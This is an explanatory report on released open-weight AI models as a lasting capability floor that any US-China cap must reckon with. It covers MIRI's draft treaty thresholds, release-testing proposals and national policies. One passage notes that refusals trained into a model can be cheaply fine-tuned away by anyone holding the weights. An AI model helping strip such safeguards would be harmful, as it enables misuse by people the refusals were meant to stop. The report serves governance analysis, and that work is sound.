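# Released open-weight models as a permanent capability floor under international AI limits

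## What released weights are and how they set a minimum

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone may download and run it. The developer cannot control how copies spread after that. Proposals for international limits on AI, especially for an agreement between the United States and China, have to account for these copies. If the two governments agreed tomorrow to cap the training or use of AI, capable models would already be on hard drives around the world. An agreement might stop anyone from building a better model, but it could not lower the available capability below the minimum set by the best model already released.

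### Weights, training and the cost of running a model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights start as random values. In training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, measures how far off each prediction is, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. By the end, the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

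The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and outsiders can use the model only by sending requests to the developer's service. With an open-weight model, outsiders have the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", which traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too. Many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders couldn't rebuild the model from scratch. This makes little difference for a limit, because someone who has the weights doesn't need to rebuild the model.

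The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One is to refine the model for specific tasks through post-training, which is further training of an existing model. This can use examples of a task, or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Another technique, inference-time scaling, is used during inference, when the finished model is run, and lets the model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try both techniques, but how far they raise what a released model can do is disputed.

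DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient example because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, documented it in detail. It was released in January 2025, and newer open models have since overtaken it. It has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each token. DeepSeek stores nearly all the weights at one byte each, so the file is roughly 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. To run the model, an operator has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of AI chips. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has more than enough. Few households own such a machine, but a university department or a small company can buy one or rent one by the hour. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, distributes the file. DeepSeek also offers the model through its own service, and Microsoft and Amazon added it to their cloud platforms within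 weeks of the release.

The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active weights by the training tokens and then by six. DeepSeek trained the base model beneath R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

leaving out the post-training that turned the base model into R1. Inference costs about two operations per active weight per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes some 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. On these figures the training run used as much arithmetic as 44 billion such answers. A person who downloads the weights skips the large bill and pays only the small one, which is why a rule about training has no purchase on a model that is already out.

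### Why nobody can take a release back

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The weights are an array of numbers, and copying them takes almost nothing beyond storage and bandwidth. Each copy is as good as the original and can itself be copied.

If something goes wrong with a closed model, its developer can add a filter, suspend an account, replace the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machine, which runs without any connection to the developer. DeepSeek published a major update to R1 as a new file a few months after the January release, and everyone who had the original file could keep using it.

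A developer or repository can delete a model's download page, which prevents new downloads unless somebody who already has the file uploads it elsewhere. An obscure model with a handful of downloads could in principle disappear this way. The most capable models are unlikely to, because many people download them soon after release. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, out of more than 200,000, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

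Licences do not reliably prevent prohibited uses of released weights. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. This is a single alleged case, but any developer enforcing a licence has to learn of the breach, identify who committed it and find a court with jurisdiction over them.

The safeguards a developer builds in before release are fragile. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on new data until the refusals weaken or disappear. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting the model for a harmless purpose. A government that wants to know what a release has made available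 should therefore assess what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

Even if copies of released weights persist, governments may be able to limit how much people can do with them by restricting the chips and hosting that heavy use requires.

### The capability floor and where a cap can stand

The capability floor is the capability of the best openly released model at a given date. The frontier is the capability of the best model of any kind, nearly always a closed one. The floor trails the frontier by months. The floor can rise but never fall, because nobody can withdraw released weights, whereas the frontier can in principle fall if the developer of the leading closed model deletes its weights.

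A cap is an agreed upper limit on measured capability or training compute. To see how a cap interacts with the floor, suppose the frontier model scores 100 on an agreed test and the best open model scores 90. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

If the parties set the cap at 80, it lies below the floor, because copies of the model that scores 90 remain in circulation. The parties can still forbid new training above 80 and order companies to stop offering anything better, but they cannot make 80 the most that anyone has. The cap would bind those who obey it and leave the advantage with everyone who kept a copy and ignores the rule. To make it effective, the parties would have to find and erase every copy in every country, including countries outside the agreement.

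A cap at 95, between the floor of 90 and the frontier of 100, is a rollback, an attempt to bring available capability below the present frontier. It is partly feasible because the closed model that scores 100 is kept on its developer's own computers, and a government with authority over the developer can have it taken out of service. The best model still available would then score at most 95, and even a stricter cap could not bring that below 90. A rollback can therefore lower available capability only by the gap between frontier and floor, here ten points, and that gap shrinks whenever an open developer catches up. In exchange for this modest gain, a party to the deal would also have to give up a product it already sells.

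With the cap at 100 or higher, the agreement is a freeze. It stops progress at or above the present frontier and requires nobody to give up anything that already exists. Open models at 90 don't prevent two governments from agreeing to this, because no released model exceeds the cap when the agreement begins. A freeze could still fail for other reasons. For example, one government may be unable to check on the other, or someone may push a released model past the cap by post-training.

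So the floor prevents a rollback to any level below it, but does not by itself prevent a freeze. People who argue that open weights have made all limits pointless and people who answer that a pause is still possible may be talking about caps at different capability levels.

Each ability has its own floor, since an open model may come close to the frontier in programming but lag well behind in biology. A cap on one dangerous skill may therefore be workable when a general cap at the same date is not. A cap on training compute limits capability only indirectly, and it does not remove models that have already been released. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden the training run behind DeepSeek-R1, which used about three times as much, but if that ceiling were adopted now, R1 would remain available.

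The floor that matters is the one in place when an agreement takes effect, and each stronger open model released during negotiations raises it. A rollback target that is safely above the floor when talks begin may be below it by the time the parties sign.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but they have no agreement to cap it. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said officials held the first session during that month's trade consultations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). At their summit in Washington soon afterwards, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the exchange on risks and benefits. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super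 Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026).

The US-China agenda is much narrower than a limit on capability. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that to set up the alert channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

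Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be, when they would come or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked him what minimal safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

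It is less clear whether the dialogue took place in November. On a loose reading, the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the promised exchange, but the formal session was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, placed that session on the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a caption that described the next dialogue as set for that month. Both accounts predate the 27th, and it remains unconfirmed that the officials met. Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks closer to open weights than anything either government has announced.

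Expectations for a binding limit are low. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. His promise of joint guardrails is hard to reconcile with that position, and it would be rash to assume the promise includes a cap.

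If the talks ever turn to a cap, the negotiators would have to decide what to do about the models already in circulation. There are three main views on this. The first is that a limit can accept what is already public as the floor and cap only what lies above it. The second is that governments must limit releases first, because each stronger open model raises the floor, which would eventually exceed any cap that didn't restrict publication. The third, sceptical view is that limits cannot hold, and that societies should adapt to a world in which anyone can get capable AI.

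## The view that a limit can start from what is already public

The most detailed plan for accepting the models already in circulation and stopping progress above them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI. In November 2025, its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft agreement with commentary on its articles. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have.

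The drafters fear artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it with anything like present methods would plausibly cause human extinction. They did not regard the models of 2025 as dangerous in this way, so their plan is unusually tolerant of open weights. If the danger lies in a model nobody has built, governments can let people keep the models they already hold, as long as they stop anyone from building a much better one. Building one takes much more than a file of weights.

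Scher and colleagues point out that a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could follow. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of AI computing power), though finding 1,000 is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. At the chip speeds the drafters assume, a run of that size would take about 77 days on 10,000 H100s and more than two years on 1,000. A secret project trying to match the best closed models of 2025 through computing power alone would therefore have to use an installation that is hard to hide, or wait a long time.

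### What Article IV forbids and permits

Article IV of the draft limits training by the amount of arithmetic in a run. It treats new models and existing ones differently:

| Size of the training run | New model | Model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Ban |
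| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer must submit its training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, so either country can block it. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including some above 10²⁴ FLOP.

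The right-hand column covers released weights. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so a laboratory could not train a downloaded model for months and call the result a small new project. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these, and the drafters concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications, because these need many chips, as new models do. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit of 10²³ FLOP allows further training worth 2 per cent of the original run, though how much this could improve the model is disputed.

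The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. They limited the computation used in training instead because developers can estimate the size of a run in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, either. Scher (2025), in an August talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where it is sensible to brake early.

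For this reason the drafters set the ban a little below the training compute of the strong open models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, their example of a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They left a margin because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is meant to spare hobbyists. A training run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, and the resulting models have so far appeared harmless.

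All of these numbers are guesses, as the drafters acknowledge, and the technical body could change them. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the consent of both the United States and China. The same thresholds appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a council of fifteen countries could change a threshold by majority vote, and a developer could go ahead if the agency had not replied within thirty days. The November draft gives the United States and China each a veto, which probably makes it easier for them to sign. The veto also makes the thresholds harder to adjust if the best released models turn out to be stronger than the drafters expected.

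### A cap below the models anyone can download

The ban on new training starts well below the size of models that are already public. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many released models and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for most of the prominent ones. For scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.

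| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 129 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 0.93 | 131 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 | 148 |
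| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 | no score |

A developer who trained a new model up to the cap would use between a quarter and a sixth of the compute behind gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5, and about a tenth of that behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Phi-4, a rough example of what the agreement would still permit, scores 17 points below Kimi K2.5, roughly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

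That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Phi-4 dates from 2024 and a developer with newer methods could do better with the same compute. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, also stayed under the cap, but Epoch AI gives no score for either. The compute column also doesn't rank the models by capability. Meta used about forty times as much compute to train Llama 3.1-405B as Microsoft used for Phi-4, and the two score about the same. A new model under the cap might well beat an older one trained with far more compute, but beating Kimi K2.5 would be much harder.

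When the agreement took effect, the best open-weight models would probably outperform anything a company could newly train, but this might not last. If methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate the drafters cite, then after about a year and a half a training run at the cap would match Kimi K2.5. This is one reason the drafters also want to ban most of the research that produces such improvements.

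The drafters don't expect a cap in this position to lower the capability that is available, though it forbids companies to build what everyone already has. Scher and colleagues would let companies go on running existing services, including the versions of ChatGPT current at the time, so the most capable AI in use would still be the best closed model of that day. In practice their plan is a freeze, even though the cap is set below both the frontier and the floor.

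The low cap also means that a run slightly over it would probably matter little, even if inspectors missed it. Unless it had unusually good methods, a laboratory that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the legal limit, would end up with something worse than Kimi K2.5, which it could have downloaded for free. To gain an advantage over the public model, it would need about six times the cap, and larger runs are easier to detect. On the 16 H100s that a group could own without monitoring, a run at the cap would take two years, and one the size of Kimi K2.5's would take more than eleven.

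This margin is less safe than it sounds, because a laboratory with secret improvements in method could get more out of a run that size than anyone expects. A sensible developer evading the limit would also train Kimi K2.5 further instead of starting from scratch. The stricter limit on post-training matters at least as much as the headline cap because the released models give everyone the same advanced starting point.

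Exempting released models from a limit makes one part of verification easier. The United States and China can both download the same weights, so neither has to worry that the other has secretly kept a copy.

Companies that obey the rules would have more to complain about. A start-up could not train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though stronger models could be downloaded for free, and it would struggle to sell a model trained under the cap. Meanwhile, companies that had finished larger models before the deadline could go on selling access to them. This would favour incumbents considerably and give the firms left out good reason to lobby against the rule. The rule could also get in the way of safety. If researchers found a serious flaw in a popular released model, nobody could train a sounder model of similar ability from scratch unless the technical body granted an exception.

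Raising the cap to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the ground that models of that size are already public, would allow developers to train better models than those with the same amount of computing as methods improved. It would also leave no margin for violations that inspectors miss. A capability limit would suit the situation better, since governments could then permit any new model that was no stronger than the best released one. But the developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was allowed, which is the problem that deterred the drafters from using capability limits.

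The low cap is therefore defensible as a way to stop progress, but its burdens fall unevenly, and governments would have to justify it to their own companies.

### Scrapped battleships and released weights

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The treaty limited the displacement of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of named capital ships, the largest vessels in their fleets. Scher and colleagues also cite the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads.

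These treaties do show that governments will sign a limit their own arsenals exceed. But they met the limit by getting rid of the excess, which they cannot do with released weights. Each battleship is a single object, and its navy knows where it is. The other side can check that it has been scrapped, and building a replacement takes years. Nobody has a list of who holds copies of a popular open model, and someone who deletes a copy cannot prove that it was the last one.

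Chips are much more like ships than weights are, because they are expensive physical objects that come from a few factories and governments can count them. The draft agreement would have each country list its larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities within 120 days. Its drafters also cite the naval treaty's ship inventories as a precedent for this requirement. The plan applies the 1922 method to hardware but does not attempt to apply it to models.

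For the models themselves, a better precedent is another agreement the drafters mention, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. It capped underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of bigger warheads, but let both sides keep the warheads they had. Article IV does much the same with training runs. The comparison is imperfect because the existing warheads belonged to two governments that guarded them closely, whereas anyone can download a released model.

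### Why the halt has to come before a dangerous model

A plan that lets everyone keep running existing models makes sense only if running them can't cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues recognise this, writing that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They say the plan would fail if a system could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, or if it could do a substantial part of AI research by itself and so find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware. In either case governments would have to control inference as well as training, which the drafters expect to be more invasive.

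A limit on using released models would also be harder to verify than a limit on training. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, while chips that only run a finished model exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the owner could still run models but would find large-scale training very inefficient. This wouldn't help if the danger came from using a model, because the same chips and connections could be used to draft a contract or plan an attack. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do.

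Companies that offer closed models already screen requests for signs of misuse, such as someone seeking help with a biological weapon, although the drafters say it is unclear how comprehensive this screening is. When someone runs released weights on their own machine, no company can screen their requests.

A model that could do AI research would also undermine the research ban. In his talk, Scher estimated that the leading AI companies have roughly one or two thousand technical staff, and that the total is perhaps 100,000 when hardware companies and others in the field are included. Inspectors could interview that many people, track where they work and encourage whistleblowers. Scher called even this monitoring a weak point of the plan. If models did most of the research, inspectors would instead have to find out whether anyone in the world was running such a model on problems in AI development.

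It is uncertain whether the models of 2026 still meet the condition. In August 2025, the drafters said only that existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index that month with a score of 150, and by April 2026 the closed model GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159. The drafters' judgement of the 2025 models may not hold for models that much stronger.

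The drafters' judgment about GPT-5 applies better to the open models of spring 2026. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released that April, scores 152, about level with GPT-5 given the margins of error. If the drafters were right about GPT-5, the open models released in April 2026 were probably still safe to leave in circulation under their plan. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because an overall score can hide unusual strength in one dangerous skill. Every stronger open model since then needs its own assessment.

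The draft does not spell out why the difference between closed and open models matters here. If a closed model proved too dangerous to run, a government could have it withdrawn and the rest of the plan could go ahead, but with an open-weight model the agreement would have to police computer use in every country where someone might have a copy. Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, and warned that further advances could make it less effective. How long it remains sufficient depends largely on what developers release before an agreement takes effect, and Article IV would not restrain them until then.

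## The view that releases must be limited first

The MIRI plan would let developers publish whatever they liked until the agreement took effect. Others think governments should limit releases first, because negotiations could take years and any open-weight model released in that time would remain available permanently. Governments could still order a company to withdraw a closed model built in the meantime.

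### Why uncertainty favours waiting

A developer that doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous can withhold the weights and still publish them later. If it publishes them now and the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can take them back. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it can justify a delay even when the model is probably harmless.

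A simple calculation shows when it does. Let B be the benefit the public would get from the model, H the harm it would do if dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Testing takes time, during which the public loses benefits worth c. A developer that releases immediately produces an expected value of B − pH. A developer that tests first, and publishes only if the model is harmless, produces (1 − p)(B − c). Testing first is better when

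p(H − B) > (1 − p)c.

The left side is the expected harm avoided, minus the benefits that a dangerous model would also have brought. The right side is the expected loss from delaying a harmless one. With invented values of 100 for B, 1,000 for H and 5 for c, a 1 per cent chance of danger gives 9 on the left and about 5 on the right, so waiting is better. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the left side falls to 4.5 and the right stays at about 5, so releasing is slightly better. A small risk of severe harm can therefore justify a delay, but not if the delay would lose too much.

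The calculation assumes that tests would expose every dangerous model. If they caught only half, a 1 per cent risk would justify no more delay than a 0.5 per cent risk does under perfect tests, and immediate release would be slightly better. Waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to study the model or prepare defences against it. Without such testing, Özcan and colleagues warn, people may find out that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

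A release also leaves governments fewer caps to choose from later, even if the model does no harm. In the earlier example, where the best open model scores 90 and the frontier model 100, publishing a model that scores 95 permanently rules out any effective cap between 90 and 95. Governments may not want such a cap today, but they might after a few more years of experience with models at that level.

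A short delay would lower the floor only slightly. The highest Epoch Capabilities Index score among the open models listed in the previous section rose from 141 in August 2025 to 152 in April 2026, or about 1.4 points a month. At that pace, if every developer delayed publication by three months, the floor at any given date would be about four points lower, which is the difference between Kimi K2.5 and its successor, K2.6. To keep the floor much lower than this, governments would have to impose far longer delays or stop some models from ever being published.

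### What a delay costs

It is hard to estimate how much the public would lose if a release were delayed. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they cite figures for related activities. One study put the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2 per cent of national GDP. That figure is of little use for estimating the loss from delaying one model, since people could keep using older open models and closed services in the meantime. The loss would fall mainly on businesses that want to keep their data on their own machines and on researchers who need the weights.

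A developer's option to publish later loses value as competitors catch up. Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models, held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary that attributes the claim to Reuters. Anthropic could at least sell its other models while it waited. A similar delay would be harder for a start-up that publishes weights to attract investors and staff.

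### When another developer publishes anyway

If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model the next day, a developer that withholds its own loses attention and customers without changing the danger or the benefits to the public. If the rival needs three months, withholding the model delays both by three months.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, is a useful test of this view. In July 2025 the company delayed the release for extra safety work, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It published gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Critics and defenders of open release call this added danger marginal risk. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability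 without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss indefinitely, the capability floor would still have risen to roughly the same level by the end of autumn.

Özcan and colleagues' second example is less convincing. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, beat Opus 4 on combined benchmark scores. But those benchmarks measured general ability, so R1 could have scored higher overall while giving less accurate answers about pathogens. The example does show that two companies can apply very different standards to models of similar strength.

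The argument for delay is therefore much stronger as a rule for all capable developers than as advice to one of them. A single developer's delay can still make a difference if that developer is well ahead of the others releasing open models. Only a model that beats every earlier open release raises the floor, so the decisions of the one or two leading developers matter most.

### Testing before release

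Amodei holds a limited form of this view. He set it out in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. US officials were considering restrictions, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing them. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

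In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

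Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, but he wants tests to settle the question for each model. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could take years to defend against. The industry letter claimed that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

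Amodei concedes that the testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Without China, the testing would have little effect on the capability floor, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

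Even if China took part, Amodei's tests would mainly keep the capability floor low for dangerous skills. A developer could still release a model that was excellent at programming and mathematics as long as it passed the tests. By the time governments signed an agreement, a broad rollback of AI capabilities might have become impossible, though a cap on biological skill might still work.

The Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues goes further. It would allow an advanced model's release only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, with stricter conditions for more capable models. If the tests were inconclusive, the weights would stay private. This would probably keep the floor lower than Amodei's proposal would, but also keep some harmless models from being released. In their article, Özcan and colleagues also present restraint as a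 way to protect open release, because one serious misuse could turn the public against it altogether.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from rapidly improving Chinese open models (Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). That motive is plausible, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and can lose customers to free ones. But Amodei opposed the ban that would have protected his company most directly, and his motive doesn't affect whether his argument about irreversible releases is sound.

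### What the pacing essays would do to the floor

Amodei's two essays on the speed of AI development concentrate on the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. None of these is a rule specifically about publishing weights.

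The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November, by which time Anthropic had also delayed its own next training run. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems building their successors, and pacing the frontier. Testing is the principle most relevant to open weights. According to Freedom Bunker, it includes a power to block releases, but the law would bind only American developers.

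Slowing only the frontier would let open developers catch up. In a post on X archived by The Code, a writer who apparently works at Anthropic presents this as an intended benefit. The writer says the company's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models and leave those catching up unconstrained, which would help challengers, "including open-weights".

This may be a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to suppress competition, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to negotiate a rollback. If companies held frontier capability at 100 for a year while open models rose from 90 to 98, a later agreement could remove only two points of capability instead of ten. Open models might not improve that quickly, because some open developers rely on distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), and a slower frontier would give them less to copy. The gap would still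 probably shrink, and a pacing policy that ignored releases would leave less capability for a stricter agreement to remove.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

In August 2026 the White House decided against testing open-weight models under its new safety framework. Officials told American AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open models would be exempt, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework came from a June executive order outlining a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation.

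The exemption probably had little direct effect on the floor. Because the programme was voluntary, Moonshot or DeepSeek could have declined to take part, and a bad result would not by itself have stopped a release. American agencies can also test published weights whenever they like, but by then the tests can only measure the floor. The exemption also weakens Washington's position in the dialogue with Beijing, because Washington would struggle to ask China to test its open models before release when the American programme leaves them out.

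Some people who share the concern about safety want the United States to release more open-weight models. Hedlin argues that if the United States holds back, Chinese models, which may have weaker safeguards, will dominate. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open models, because each would then give up something comparable.

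That may be right about the bargaining, but every American model that outperformed the Chinese ones would raise the general floor before the bargaining began. Hedlin's plan would suit a later agreement best if developers found a reliable way to remove dangerous skills from the weights, because the floor for those skills could then stay low while the general floor rose. He treats finding such a method as a research goal that the United States is well placed to pursue.

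China has more influence over the floor than any other country, and its policy is less settled than it looks. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi next spoke of the need to ensure "security and controllability". Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

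Webster is confident that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is reasonable, though officials may have let the models through without examining them closely. Open releases have brought China foreign users and prestige, and they let companies with few chips spread their models without serving every user themselves. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need.

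If that happens, the timing of the crackdown will matter more than its severity. A ban on Chinese releases imposed before a dangerous model came out could keep the floor below that model's capabilities for as long as developers outside China remained behind. A ban prompted by an attack with a released model would come too late to remove that model, so Chinese negotiators would face the same floor as everyone else.

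## The view that limits cannot hold and societies should adapt

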